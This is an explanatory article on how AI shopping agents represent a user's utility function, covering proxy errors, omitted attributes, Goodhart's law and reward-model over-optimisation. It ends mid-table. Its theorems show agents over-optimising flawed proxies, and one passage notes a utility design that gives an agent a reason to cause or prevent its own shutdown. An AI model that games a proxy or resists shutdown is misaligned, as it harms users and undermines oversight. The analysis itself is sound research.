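# Utility functions for AI agents that act for users: specifying, learning and eliciting them

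## What it means to give an agent a user's utility function

A delegated agent is an AI system that makes choices on behalf of a user, such as buying, investing or negotiating. Suppose a traveller asks one for the cheapest flight home, and the agent buys a nonrefundable ticket with a 22-hour layover. The ticket was the cheapest on sale, so the agent did what it was asked. But the traveller also cared about travel time and being able to cancel, and had not thought to mention either.

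To do better, the agent needs a description of what the traveller prefers. The standard form in economics is a utility function, which gives each option a number, with higher numbers for preferred options. An agent with the right function for the traveller could score every flight on sale and buy the one with the highest score. Economists, marketing researchers and computer scientists have all studied whether software can hold such a function for a particular person and where the numbers would come from.

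Say the traveller can choose among three flights:

| Flight | Fare | Travel time | Refundable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonstop | $420 | 6 hours | yes |
| One-stop | $310 | 9 hours | yes |
| Overnight | $240 | 31 hours | no |

Each row describes a bundle, which lists the amount of each good or feature that a choice delivers. Fare, travel time and refundability are attributes, which are features of an option that the user may care about. This traveller likes the one-stop flight best, then the nonstop, then the overnight one.

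The traveller's preference relation is the complete record of such comparisons. The notation x ≽ y means that the traveller likes bundle x at least as much as bundle y. The traveller is indifferent if both x ≽ y and y ≽ x hold, and strictly prefers x if only x ≽ y holds. A utility function u represents the relation when u(x) ≥ u(y) exactly when x ≽ y.

### When a utility function exists

A utility function can represent a user's preferences only if they are complete and transitive. Completeness means that for any two options, the user likes one at least as much as the other. Transitivity means that if x ≽ y and y ≽ z, then x ≽ z, where ≽ means "is at least as good as". For a finite list of options, these two conditions are also sufficient, because we can set each option's utility to the number of options on the list, including itself, that it is at least as good as. If the user prefers a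 one-stop flight to a nonstop and the nonstop to an overnight flight, the three flights get utilities of 3, 2 and 1.

A single utility function cannot represent preferences that are cyclic or incomplete. If a traveller strictly prefers the nonstop to the one-stop, the one-stop to the overnight and the overnight to the nonstop, the nonstop's utility would have to be greater than itself. A traveller with incomplete preferences may be unable to say whether saving three hours is worth $110, and still be unable to say after the airline cuts the fare by a dollar. This is not indifference, because an indifferent traveller would choose the flight once it got cheaper. A single function cannot represent this, because it always ranks one option higher or scores them equally. Economists sometimes use a set of functions instead, and rank x at least as high as y only when every function in the set does.

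When there are infinitely many options, preferences are usually also required to be continuous. Roughly, this means that if the traveller strictly prefers x to y, they also strictly prefer bundles close enough to x over bundles close enough to y. Gérard Debreu proved in 1954 that a complete, transitive and continuous preference relation over bundles of measurable attributes always has a continuous utility function.

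The standard counterexample resembles the traveller's request. Suppose someone always takes the lower fare, however small the difference, and uses travel time only to break ties. These preferences are complete and transitive, but if fares and times vary continuously, no utility function represents them. At every fare, the function would need an interval between its value for a slow flight and its value for a fast one, and the intervals for different fares could not overlap. Only countably many such intervals fit on the number line, and there are uncountably many fares. Real fares come in whole cents, so a working agent does not meet the problem in this form. Still, a request for "the cheapest flight", read literally, means that no amount of saved time is worth one extra cent.

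These are conditions on an idealised user, and many people violate them when they actually choose.

### Ranks, sizes and risk

So far, only the order of the numbers matters. The traveller's three flights could have utilities of 3, 2 and 1, or 10, 9 and 1, or 10, 2 and 1, and the agent would buy the one-stop flight in each case. Economists call such a utility function ordinal. It represents the same preferences after any transformation that keeps the order.

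All three functions rank the flights identically, but they can lead to different choices when the outcome is uncertain. Suppose the one-stop flight is full. The agent can book the nonstop now, or it can join a waiting list that gives an even chance of the one-stop seat and otherwise leaves only the overnight flight. If the agent averages the utilities, the waiting list is worth 2 on the first set of numbers, the same as the nonstop. On the second set, the waiting list is worth 5.5 and the nonstop 9, so the agent should book now. On the third, the waiting list is still worth 5.5 but the nonstop is worth only 2, so the agent should wait.

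John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out in the 1940s when averaging of this kind is legitimate. Their theorem is about preferences over lotteries, where a lottery is a list of outcomes with a probability for each. It assumes completeness and transitivity again, now for lotteries, and adds two axioms:

- Continuity: if the user prefers L to M and M to N, some mixture of L and N is exactly as good as M.
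- Independence: if the user prefers L to M, then the user also prefers a mixture of L with any third lottery N to the same mixture of M with N. The part that the two mixtures share should make no difference.

A user who satisfies all four ranks lotteries by expected utility:

EU(L) = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

Here pᵢ is the probability of outcome xᵢ. The theorem also suggests how to find the utilities. We can assign 1 to the one-stop flight and 0 to the overnight flight, then ask the traveller what chance of getting the one-stop flight, and otherwise the overnight flight, would be exactly as good as a guaranteed nonstop seat. If the answer is 80%, the nonstop has utility 0.8.

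A function of this sort is cardinal. Its zero and unit are arbitrary, as in Celsius and Fahrenheit, but choosing them fixes every other value. Differences in utility are meaningful, so we can say that the difference between the overnight flight and the nonstop is four times the difference between the nonstop and the one-stop. This ratio reflects which gambles the traveller would accept. It does not measure pleasure or allow comparisons between travellers. An agent that invests money needs a cardinal function, but a ranking is enough for one that picks among items in stock at known prices.

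### The user's utility, the proxy and the behaviour

Discussions of "the agent's utility function" tend to conflate three things. The user's utility represents what the user prefers. The proxy utility is the function the agent optimises, which may differ from the user's. The agent's behaviour is what it does. In the flight example, the user's utility ranked the one-stop flight first. The proxy was the negative of the fare, which ranked the overnight flight first, and the agent optimised that proxy correctly.

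An agent with the traveller's own ranking might still have bought the overnight ticket because the airline's page failed to load the other fares. Someone who sees only the booking cannot tell whether the agent used the wrong proxy for the traveller's preferences or failed to find the better options, and these problems need different fixes. Consistent behaviour always fits some utility function, but that helps little here, because a function fitted to the agent's bookings describes the agent, and the traveller may want something else entirely.

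*The Coasean Singularity?*, a chapter by Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues on the economics of AI agents, divides the design problem the same way. A developer has to draw out the user's preferences, a step economists call elicitation, and then make sure that the agent follows them.

How visible the proxy is depends on how the agent works. A planning program can hold an explicit function. For example, a programmer might score each flight by starting at zero and subtracting the fare, $20 for each hour of travel, and $60 if the ticket is nonrefundable. The program then computes −540 for the nonstop flight, −490 for the one-stop and −920 for the overnight, and books the one-stop. Anyone who opens the file can see how much an hour is worth. If the $20 were changed to $40, the program would book the nonstop instead.

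An agent built on a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to produce more text, usually contains no explicit utility function. It has instructions from its developer and its user, and tendencies that training left in its weights, the millions or billions of numbers used to compute its output. It may also have notes from earlier conversations. Together these determine which flight the agent books, so one can speak of an implicit proxy utility, but it may change when the user words the request differently.

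One advantage of a language model agent is that it can take any statement or request as input, including "I hate airports". Shahidi and colleagues point out that conventional recommendation systems take inputs of a fixed form and work only in the setting they were trained for. Netflix's system cannot recommend a financial product, even if a person's viewing history hints at which one would suit them.

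### Where the proxy comes from, and two ways it fails

A proxy utility is either written by someone or learned from data. The $20-an-hour formula is written. The user could have written it, but so could a developer who has never met the user and picked a number that seemed sensible. A learned proxy is a function that a program fits to past purchases, ratings or answers to questions. A language model agent combines the two, since people write the agent's instructions but its tendencies come from training data, most of it produced by people other than the user.

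*Agents to the Rescue?* (West, Ariely and colleagues, 1999) uses a thought experiment to show how much the source of a utility function matters. A benefactor will give you a laptop but will not let you pick it. A machine will choose the model that scores highest on your values, and you may decide only how it learns them. It can use your past computer purchases, your choices among hypothetical laptops, your ratings of whole laptops (from which it works out a weight for each attribute), or your own statement of how important each attribute is. The last option is close to writing the function yourself. West and colleagues thought that the two methods based on choices suit people with practice in buying the product, and that ratings suit novices and rare purchases such as cameras, though rating takes more effort.

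Both sources had produced failures by then. Blockbuster, the video rental chain, tested an in-store system named Take10 that recommended ten films based on a customer's rental history. It never asked whether the customer had liked the films, and it could not distinguish between family members who shared a card. It was unpopular with customers and did not last long. The property site Realtor.com relied on written answers instead. It asked buyers for neighbourhoods, a maximum price and a minimum number of bedrooms, and used these to screen its listings. West and colleagues cited earlier research in which cut-offs of this kind led to worse decisions, because they eliminate options the buyer would have liked. Buyers never see houses priced slightly above their limit, so they have no reason to revise it.

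Shahidi and colleagues sort such failures by where information is lost. Articulation limits arise when users cannot fully or consistently specify what they want. For example, nobody will rank the whole Netflix catalogue, even if they could in principle. The agent can also misinterpret what the user did express, through a bad inference or through hallucination (language models' tendency to make things up), and the paper calls these synthesis limits.

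The traveller who said only "cheapest" ran into an articulation limit. If the traveller had asked for "cheapest, but nothing overnight" and the agent had bought the same ticket, that would have been a synthesis failure. The distinction is not always this clear. A human travel agent would probably have guessed that few people want to spend 22 hours in an airport to save $70, so one could also fault the AI agent for a poor inference from the original request. Whether the agent is at fault depends on how much it ought to fill in. Shahidi and colleagues treat this as a separate design problem, in which the agent must learn when to act and when to defer to the user.

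They also argue that the difficulty grows with the number of attributes. A person selling a home mostly cares about price and speed, so the agent has to learn one trade-off. A buyer may care about price, location, commute, schools, safety, layout, age, style and resale value, and with that many attributes, small errors in what the buyer reports can propagate. They therefore expect people to adopt agents sooner where few attributes matter.

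### Shopping agents from 1999 to late 2026

West and colleagues adopted a 1995 definition of an electronic agent as a program that "knows" its user's preferences and can act on the user's behalf without supervision. They gave it four roles borrowed from human agents: a tutor who helps clients find out what they want, a clerk who searches and screens, an advisor who recommends, and a banker who negotiates and pays.

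The products of the time mostly did the middle two jobs. Firefly recommended films and music by matching a user's ratings with those of like-minded people. PersonaLogic asked car buyers which features they wanted and filtered out cars that lacked them. For the banker's role, West and colleagues cited a British Telecom trial in which an agent negotiated with long-distance carriers over price and bandwidth in real time.

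By late 2026, agents that can pay for purchases are available to the general public. Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026), a data page on the shopping days from Black Friday to Cyber Monday, covers agent orders at the merchants Forter protects against fraud. In the week to November 29, Meta's Muse, released only that September, placed 53% of these orders, xAI's Grok 19% and OpenAI's ChatGPT 18%. For most orders, the agent used the store's ordinary web pages, filling the cart and typing in the payment details as a person would. Forter counted 197 times as many agent orders as in the previous year's peak season.

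AI agents made fewer than 1% of US purchases over Black Friday and Cyber Monday, according to Ndidi Oteh, the head of the consultancy Accenture Song. Lichtenberg's *Top AI execs dissect the great uneven adoption* (2026) quotes Oteh and gives similar figures from two companies that handle transactions. Shoppers' reluctance only partly explains the low share, because retailers also decide whether agents can buy from them. Some let agents complete purchases, but Amazon blocks outside agents while it builds its own, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Knock. Retailers Decide How Wide to Open the Door* (2026).

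Consumers' stated willingness to let an AI agent shop for them varies a great deal with the survey question. In Accenture's January 2026 survey of 25,590 consumers in 16 countries, 9% were open to fully autonomous shopping. Chain Store Age reported, also from Accenture's research, that 32% would let an agent make the final decision within set limits on price and preference, as long as they made the payment themselves. ConsumerAffairs (2026) reported that 69% of Americans in a survey by the marketing agency Croud would let AI buy "something" without approving the transaction. That 69% could include people who would delegate only a small purchase, so the results conflict less than they seem to.

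We don't yet know which purchases people would delegate to agents first. In a small survey of 322 US consumers, Gartner (2026) found that the share willing to let AI make the purchase decision was highest, at 11%, in low-stakes categories such as personal care and household supplies. This fits the expectation that agents will spread first where few attributes matter. Oteh expects people to delegate travel first and paper towels later, because they are already used to taking recommendations from booking sites.

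## How an error in the utility function changes what the agent buys

A proxy utility rarely matches the user's own exactly, so it helps to know how much a given error costs. Suppose a user asks an agent to stock the pantry with rice and beans. Both cost $1 a pound, and the budget is $100. The user's utility from x pounds of rice and y pounds of beans is

u(x, y) = √(xy)

This user wants both foods, and a pantry without beans has a utility of 0 no matter how much rice it holds. The best order is 50 pounds of each, which has a utility of 50.

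Suppose the agent's proxy has the same form as the user's utility function, xᵃy¹⁻ᵃ, with a between 0 and 1, but its weight on rice, a, may be wrong. The user's own a is 0.5. An agent that maximises a function of this form, called a Cobb–Douglas function, always spends the share a of the budget on rice. We can therefore work out what it orders and use the user's function to calculate what the order is worth.

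| Weight on rice | Rice (lb) | Beans (lb) | User's utility | Utility loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (correct) | 50 | 50 | 50 | none |
| 0.55 | 55 | 45 | 49.75 | 0.5% |
| 0.6 | 60 | 40 | 48.99 | 2% |
| 0.7 | 70 | 30 | 45.83 | 8% |
| 0.8 | 80 | 20 | 40 | 20% |
| 0.9 | 90 | 10 | 30 | 40% |
| 1 (beans omitted) | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100% |

The utility loss is the user's utility from the best affordable bundle minus their utility from the bundle the agent picked. An ordinal utility function has no fixed scale, so the percentage loss depends on which function is used. The function xy ranks every order the same way as √(xy), but with xy the loss in the third row would be 4%. With √(xy), the percentage loss is also the share of the budget wasted, because a well-spent budget of m dollars gives a utility of m/2. The order with 60 pounds of rice is worth as much to the user as $97.98 spent well, so the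 agent has wasted about $2. With a weight of 0.9, it wastes $40.

*An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) compares such losses to mistakes by human shoppers. The comparison takes market prices as given, which is reasonable for one agent buying rice.

### Why small errors in the weights cost little

Raising the agent's weight from 0.6 to 0.7 doubles the error but roughly quadruples the loss. If the weight is 0.5 + d, the user's utility is 50√(1 − 4d²). For small d this is about 50(1 − 2d²), so the share of utility lost is about 2d², or 2% for d = 0.1 and 8% for d = 0.2. The approximation is only accurate near the optimum. For d = 0.4 it gives a loss of 32%, while the exact loss is 40%.

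The reason is general. At the best order, the last dollar spent on rice does the user exactly as much good as the last dollar spent on beans. Otherwise the user could do better by moving a dollar from one to the other. So the first dollar that the agent misplaces costs almost nothing. Each further dollar costs more than the one before, because beans become scarcer and rice more plentiful. If V(h) is the user's utility after the agent moves h dollars from beans to rice, the slope V′(0) is zero and the loss is roughly

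V(0) − V(h) ≈ ½ |V″(0)| h²

In the pantry example this comes to h²/100, so moving $10 costs about one unit of utility.

This argument holds only if the optimum is interior, meaning that the best bundle contains some of each good and the agent can adjust the amounts a little at a time. Suppose instead that the user is choosing between two brands of rice and has no use for variety. Their utility is 0.52x + 0.48y, so they should spend everything on the first brand, for a utility of 52. A proxy with a weight of 0.51 on the first brand leads to the same order and causes no loss. A proxy with a weight of 0.49 leads the agent to buy only the second brand, and the loss jumps to 4 units, or almost 8%. The error has no effect until it reverses the ranking. A small error can do that only when the brands are nearly equally good, so the loss is still limited, but the limit is proportional to the error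 rather than to its square.

In the pantry example, errors don't add up as the number of attributes grows, although Shahidi and colleagues feared they would for home buyers. With n equally important foods, and each weight off by about 20%, the loss is about ½ × 0.2², or 2%, whether n is 2 or 200. The agent can set the amount of each food separately, so the loss depends on the average squared error.

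Errors have a different effect when each option comes as a package. Hadfield and Koh describe a model by Liang (2025) in which "AI clones" search for a partner for the people they represent. The clones can search an infinite population but represent their owners imperfectly. When there are enough dimensions to match on, even small errors in representation leave people worse off than if they had met just two candidates in person. Choosing a house is more like choosing a partner than placing a pantry order, because a buyer can't combine the kitchen of one house with the commute of another.

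### A bound that holds for any set of options

A cruder guarantee needs no assumptions about the shape of the utility function. Suppose the proxy û is within e of the user's utility u on every option that the agent could choose. Let z* be the best option for the user and ẑ the option with the highest proxy score. Then

u(ẑ) ≥ û(ẑ) − e ≥ û(z*) − e ≥ u(z*) − 2e

The first and last steps use the limit on the error, once for each option. The middle step holds because the agent picked ẑ, so ẑ scores at least as high as z*. The user therefore loses at most 2e. If the agent's search may stop up to d short of the highest score, the user loses at most 2e + d.

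The loss can be close to 2e. Suppose one laptop is worth 80 to the user and another 60, but the proxy scores them 70 and 71. The errors are 10 and 11, so e is 11 and the bound is 22. The agent buys the worse laptop, and the user loses 20.

The loss is usually much smaller than the bound. In the pantry example, the proxy with a weight of 0.6 differs most from the user's utility, by 7.5, for an order of about 93 pounds of rice and 7 of beans. The bound is therefore 15, but the actual loss is 1. Some errors cause no loss at all. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that equals the true score plus a constant. Its scores are all wrong, but it ranks the options correctly, so the agent still makes the right choice.

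An error in the utility function can even help an agent that learns by trial and error. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) studies policy gradient training, which makes an AI model's highly scored outputs more likely. It proves that a model trained this way can get stuck for a long time on mediocre outputs that it already produces often. A proxy that underrates those outputs can steer the model away from them, so that it improves faster than it would with the correct scores. This benefit does not extend to an agent that simply compares the scores of everything on sale, because such an agent cannot get stuck in this way.

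The bound is only useful if e is small on every option. A proxy that is accurate on average can still have a large error on one item, and the agent may pick that item because of the error. A proxy that ignores an attribute is especially likely to have a large error on some item.

### Attributes that the proxy leaves out

The last row of the pantry table shows an agent whose proxy counts only rice. It spends all the money on rice and leaves the user with nothing of value, although more rice is something the user wants. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, worked out when this happens in general. Their model has these parts:

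- A state of the world is a list of L attributes, s₁ to s_L, and the user's utility U rises strictly with each of them.
- A state is feasible if C(s) ≤ 0. The function C also rises strictly with each attribute, so having more of anything uses up a shared resource.
- Each attribute i has a floor bᵢ, below which it cannot fall.
- The proxy depends on only J of the attributes, where J is less than L, and it rises strictly with each of those.
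- The agent changes the state gradually. In the long run it pushes the proxy score as high as the limits allow.

U, C and the proxy are all continuous. For the pantry, C is x + y − 100 and the floor for beans is zero.

They prove in Theorem 1 that if the state settles down, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its floor. Suppose the state has settled and some beans are left. The agent could give up a few beans and spend the freed money on rice. This would raise the proxy score, which counts rice but not beans, so the agent had not finished optimising, which contradicts the assumption that the state had settled. The same argument works for any omitted attribute above its floor. The agent gives up beans because they use money that could buy rice, even if it doesn't dislike them.

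As Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out, the outcome isn't necessarily bad for the user. Someone who barely cares about beans might choose an order without any. The damage depends on how much the omitted attributes matter to the user and how far their levels can fall.

The paper's example is a system that recommends content. Its designer cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the designer's utility is the sum of the four. Attention and screen space are limited, so the sum of the squares of the four amounts can be at most 100. The designer's utility is highest at 5 of each, for a total of 20. But well-being and diversity are hard to measure, so the proxy is revenue plus engagement quality.

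Suppose that the system starts with 2 units each of revenue and engagement quality and 6 each of diversity and well-being, and that the agent treats the two attributes in each pair alike. The designer's total then changes as follows:

| Stage | Revenue and engagement quality (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy score | Designer's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 6 | 4 | 16 |
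| Spare capacity used up | 3.7 | 6 | 7.5 | 19.5 |
| Best point | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Further optimisation | 6.4 | 3 | 12.8 | 18.8 |
| End | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The proxy score rises at every stage. The designer's total also rises at first, because the agent uses spare capacity and corrects a real imbalance, but it then falls and ends below where it started. Someone who checked the system halfway through would have concluded that it was working well.

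If no amount can go below zero, the final total depends only on how many attributes the proxy includes. It is 10 with one attribute, 14.1 with two, 17.3 with three and 20 with all four. Leaving out two attributes therefore reduces the total by 29% from its maximum. This loss is serious but not catastrophic, and it cannot get worse in this example. Driving diversity below zero would free no capacity, because the square of a negative number is positive.

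### How low the omitted attributes can fall

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's Theorem 2 gives the conditions for unlimited loss. For every utility level u, however low, the set of feasible states worth at least u to the user must be compact, which here means that it includes its boundary and does not stretch to infinity in any direction. Loosely, if the agent pushes the world far enough in any direction, the result is either impossible or undesirable.

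Under this condition, for any utility level u and any proxy that omits an attribute k, there is a threshold B such that if the floor of attribute k is lower than B, fully optimising the proxy leaves the user with a utility of u or less. Conversely, if these losses occur for every choice of u, proxy and k, the sets must be compact.

The proof of the main direction builds on the argument for Theorem 1. Compactness guarantees that some state has the highest proxy score among the feasible states worth at least u to the user. The threshold ensures that attribute k is above its floor in that state, so the agent can lower k slightly and use the freed resource to raise something that the proxy counts. The new state has a higher proxy score than any feasible state worth u or more, so it must be worth less than u. An agent that keeps raising the proxy score will eventually pass the highest score possible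 in states worth at least u.

When an agent's utility function omits something the designer values, the loss depends on how low that thing can fall. Suppose a designer values revenue r, which cannot be negative, and well-being w, which cannot fall below some floor. The designer's utility is r + w, and the limit is r² + w ≤ 100. The best total is about 100, almost all of it well-being. An agent that counts only revenue pushes well-being to its floor. If the floor is 0, revenue reaches 10 and the total is 10. If the floor is −44, revenue reaches 12 and the total is −32. If the floor is −300, revenue reaches 20 and the total is −280. Each extra unit of revenue requires giving up more well-being than the last, and the agent keeps making the trade because it counts only revenue.

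Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also give a condition that is easier to check. They define an attribute's sensitivity as the utility gained from a little more of it, divided by the resources this takes. The condition applies when U and C are sums of separate terms, one for each attribute, and the resources needed for an extra unit never become negligible. The sets are then compact if each attribute's sensitivity falls towards zero, without ever rising, as the attribute grows. Diminishing returns of this sort are common.

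How much a delegated agent can lose depends largely on what it has permission to do. An agent with a prepaid card and a $100 limit can waste up to $100. One that can borrow, trade on margin or sign a contract can leave the user in debt. The user can also lose privacy, since an agent that counts only the price may give away personal data for a discount.

### When an omission does less harm

Both theorems assume that the agent can always trade an omitted attribute for one that the proxy counts. Suppose the shop sells rice and beans only in one-dollar bags that hold half a pound of each. An agent that counts only rice buys 100 bags, and the user gets the ideal order. When two attributes rise together, a proxy can safely leave one out. In real markets the link is usually looser. Hotels with clean rooms probably tend to have helpful staff, but an agent that searches for the cleanest room in the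 city may find a hotel where the staff are unhelpful.

A short menu also limits what the agent can trade away. Suppose the flight formula from the previous section, which values an hour of travel at $20, is the traveller's own utility function, so that the one-stop flight is best. An agent that values an hour at between about $0.50 and $36 still books the one-stop flight, so even a large error in that range does no harm. At $40 an hour, it books the nonstop, and the traveller loses the equivalent of $50. An agent that ignores travel time books the overnight flight, and the traveller loses the equivalent of $430. If the overnight flight has already sold out, the same agent books the one-stop flight and the traveller loses nothing. An omission may therefore do harm only when the menu includes an option that the agent ranks first because of it.

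Limiting how hard the agent optimises can also help. In the recommendation example, an agent that stopped at the best point would have delivered the full 20 units. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proves a related result for highly capable agents with imperfect objectives: limiting their capabilities by the right amount prevents catastrophe and still produces valuable outcomes. Knowing where to stop is difficult because the proxy score keeps rising past the best point.

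Another remedy is to forbid the agent from changing anything that the proxy leaves out. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if the omitted attributes stay at their starting values, and the proxy is the user's utility with those values filled in, every gain in the proxy is an equal gain for the user. For example, a user who already has 50 pounds of beans and 20 of rice can give the agent $30 and tell it to leave the beans alone. The agent buys 30 pounds of rice, which is the right purchase. This remedy is harder to apply when nobody can list what the proxy omits and tell the agent to leave it alone. The user can also revise the proxy as the agent works.

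### Goodhart's law and the tails of the error

The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern worded Goodhart's law as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." In his own 1975 version, which was about monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart argued that statistical regularities tend to collapse when someone uses them for control. For a shopping agent, the measure is the proxy score. High-scoring items may generally be good for the user, but the agent buys the one with the highest score, which may not be typical of them.

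A standard model of this error is M = G + ξ, where M is an option's proxy score, G is its true value to the user, and ξ is the error. The harder the agent optimises, the higher an option's M must be for the agent to choose it.

Errors in an agent's value estimates can lead to bad purchases even if no single estimate is biased. Suppose that 100 sofas are on sale for $550 each and each is worth $500 to the user. The agent estimates their values with a typical error of $50, too high as often as too low. On average, the highest of the 100 estimates will be about $625, so the agent buys a sofa for $50 more than it is worth to the user. Choosing the highest estimate favours overestimates. This effect is called the optimizer's curse, and *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018) links it to Goodhart's law.

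How bad this can get depends on the tails of the error distribution, meaning how often very large errors occur. If the tails are thin, as in a normal distribution, very large errors are so rare that an option with an outstanding score is usually good. If the tails are heavy, an outstanding score may come from one enormous error. For example, most value estimates in an online shop may be off by a few percent, while a few listings have a misplaced decimal point or a photograph of a different product. An agent that looks at ten listings will probably not see any of the faulty ones, but an agent that searches a million for the best bargain is likely to choose one.

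*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) calculates what happens when the error in the score is independent of the true value. If both are normally distributed, the correlation between score and true value among the top options falls towards zero extremely slowly. If the true value is bounded and the error follows a power law, a common heavy-tailed distribution, that correlation turns negative. As selection becomes stricter, the average true value of the selected options then rises at first, drops sharply, and ends up where it would have been with no selection. If the true value has the heavier tail, the score remains an excellent guide to it.

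The difference between normal and heavy-tailed errors is very large in practice. Suppose a proxy has a correlation of 0.99 with the true value across all options. By El-Mhamdi and Hoang's rough formulas, if the errors are normal, an agent can select as narrowly as the top one in about 50 billion options before the proxy stops being informative. If the errors are heavy-tailed, selecting more narrowly than the top 14% can become counterproductive, and selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. A high correlation on past data is therefore weak evidence that an agent can safely maximise a proxy.

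They also simulated a recommendation algorithm whose designers underestimate how much past content shapes what the user wants next. Across 100,000 versions of the algorithm, the designers' measure correlated at 0.8 with the true goal. The version with the highest score on the measure, 61,099, scored only 986 on the true goal, where 56,539 was possible.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, reached similar conclusions about training language models. Developers often train these models to maximise the score from a reward model, which predicts how people would rate a response. Stronger optimisation can raise true utility without limit if the reward model's errors are thin-tailed and independent. If the errors are heavy-tailed, the score can grow without limit while true utility ends up no higher than before training.

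They then measured the scores that two open-source reward models gave to tens of thousands of texts. The scores looked mostly thin-tailed, which suggests but does not prove that the errors are too. Both models were fairly small and rated text, so the result may not apply to proxies for purchases. One safeguard they suggest does apply, which is to use a proxy with a maximum score, so that it cannot overrate an option by an unlimited amount. For instance, a shopping agent could treat any discount above 60% as 60%.

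The independence assumption is doubtful in shopping, where a seller of poor goods may have more reason to buy fake reviews. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) dropped this assumption in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*. They found that for normal distributions, optimising the proxy still raises the true value as long as the true value varies more than the error. If the two are uncorrelated and the error has a quarter of the variance, about 80% of each extra point of proxy score is true value. They call this case benign because the user keeps gaining, even though the proxy becomes a poor guide to the differences among the top options. They also constructed a case in which heavy-tailed errors are largest for the worst options, and optimising the proxy drives the true value to its minimum.

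*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that nobody can tell in advance which case applies, because measuring the error would require the true goal in mathematical form. It concludes that developers of general-purpose AI need to set a limit on optimisation. The argument is weaker for everyday purchases, where the user can inspect a sofa and return it. But the extreme errors in a heavy tail are rare, so a user who is happy with 50 orders in a row has learned little about an error that affects one listing in a million.

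How hard to optimise also depends on how much data the proxy rests on. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived a rule for proxies fitted to pairwise comparisons, in which someone states which of two options is better. They assume that true values follow a normal distribution. The gain over an uninformed choice is then at most

σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

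Here σ is the spread of the true values, M is now the number of comparisons, and p is the share of possible options that are relevant to a given request. K measures how far the agent's choices differ from what it would have picked without the proxy. For an agent that takes the best-scoring of N options, K is close to log N − 1 when N is large. The smaller of the two terms sets the limit, so optimising harder stops helping once K exceeds what the data can support.

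Aouad and colleagues tested how the gain grows with the number of comparisons, M. They used a large reward model in place of human judges to produce up to 300,000 comparisons between texts. They then trained smaller models on these comparisons and used each to pick the best of up to 8,192 responses. The gain grew roughly with √(log M). This formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation with clean labels and about 95% to 96% with noisy ones. Log M alone fitted almost as well, so the slow growth is better established than the exact formula. If the gain were exactly proportional to √(log M), going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would increase it by only about 40%.

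They have not tested the rule on purchases or with human judges. If it holds in those settings, an agent that has learned its user's preferences from a few dozen comparisons would gain little by scoring thousands of listings.

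## Writing a utility function down and making a language model follow it

The simplest way to give an agent a utility function is to write one. Most written functions have the form of the flight formula in the first section, which scored each attribute separately and added up the scores:

U(x) = w₁u₁(x₁) + w₂u₂(x₂) + … + wₙuₙ(xₙ)

Here xᵢ is the level of attribute i, uᵢ turns that level into a score, and the weight wᵢ sets how much the attribute counts. The score does not have to change linearly with the level, since a tenth hour of travel may bother someone more than the first. This form is attractive because it is short. Ten attributes with five levels each make almost ten million bundles, but an additive function covers them all with 50 weighted scores, which the writer can base on the user's answers to questions.

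### When attributes add up

An additive function fits a user only if their preferences satisfy a condition called mutual preferential independence. When options differ in only some attributes, the user must rank them the same way whatever levels the other attributes are fixed at, and this must hold for every choice of which attributes to fix. For example, a traveller who would pay $60 to arrive three hours earlier when both tickets are refundable must also be willing to pay it when neither is. Gérard Debreu proved in 1960 that if preferences are continuous and at least three attributes matter, this condition guarantees that an additive function exists. With only two attributes, a stronger condition is needed.

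Goods that are useful only together break the condition. Suppose going to a concert in another city is worth $200 to a user. The concert ticket costs $120 and the train ticket costs $50, so buying both leaves the user $30 ahead. But the train ticket is worth buying only if the user also has the concert ticket, and an additive function has to give it the same value either way. If the programmer splits the $200 evenly, the agent buys the train ticket, because $100 is more than $50, but not the concert ticket, because $100 is less than $120. The user has then paid for a train journey they have no reason to take. If the programmer instead assigns $140 to the concert ticket and $60 to the train ticket, the agent buys both, but it would also buy the concert ticket on a day when the trains had sold out.

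The usual fix is to merge the two attributes into one, such as "can attend the concert", or to add a term that counts only when both tickets are present. This works well if the writer knows which goods belong together. Ten attributes have 45 pairs, so covering every possible interaction makes the function much longer.

Some interactions disappear when we rescale the function. In the pantry example, where the user's utility was √(xy), a pound of beans was worth more to someone with plenty of rice. But the logarithm of that function, ½ log x + ½ log y, is additive and gives the same ranking of orders that contain both foods. Rescaling this way doesn't work for gambles, because it changes which ones the agent accepts. For gambles, an additive function requires that the user care only about the chances for each attribute separately. The concertgoer doesn't meet this requirement. They value an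 even chance of both tickets or neither, but they place no value on getting exactly one ticket chosen by a coin toss, although both gambles give them a 50% chance of each ticket.

Instructions to the agent can break the condition too. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) considers an agent that its user can shut down. If the utility function adds the utility of a shutdown to the utility of the task, the shutdown has a fixed value, and the agent has a reason either to cause it or to prevent it. The user wants the agent to stop when told to and to carry on otherwise, so the value of stopping has to depend on the instruction.

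### Weights, limits and priorities

People rarely give instructions as weights. They are more likely to set a limit ("no more than $200 a night") or a priority ("location first, then price"). These instructions can lead to very different bookings. The user in this example needs a hotel near a conference and would pay $40 a night for an extra point of guest rating and $2 a night for each minute cut from the walk.

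| Hotel | Price per night | Walk | Guest rating | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lodge | $95 | 45 min | 6.9 | 91 |
| Station | $140 | 25 min | 8.0 | 130 |
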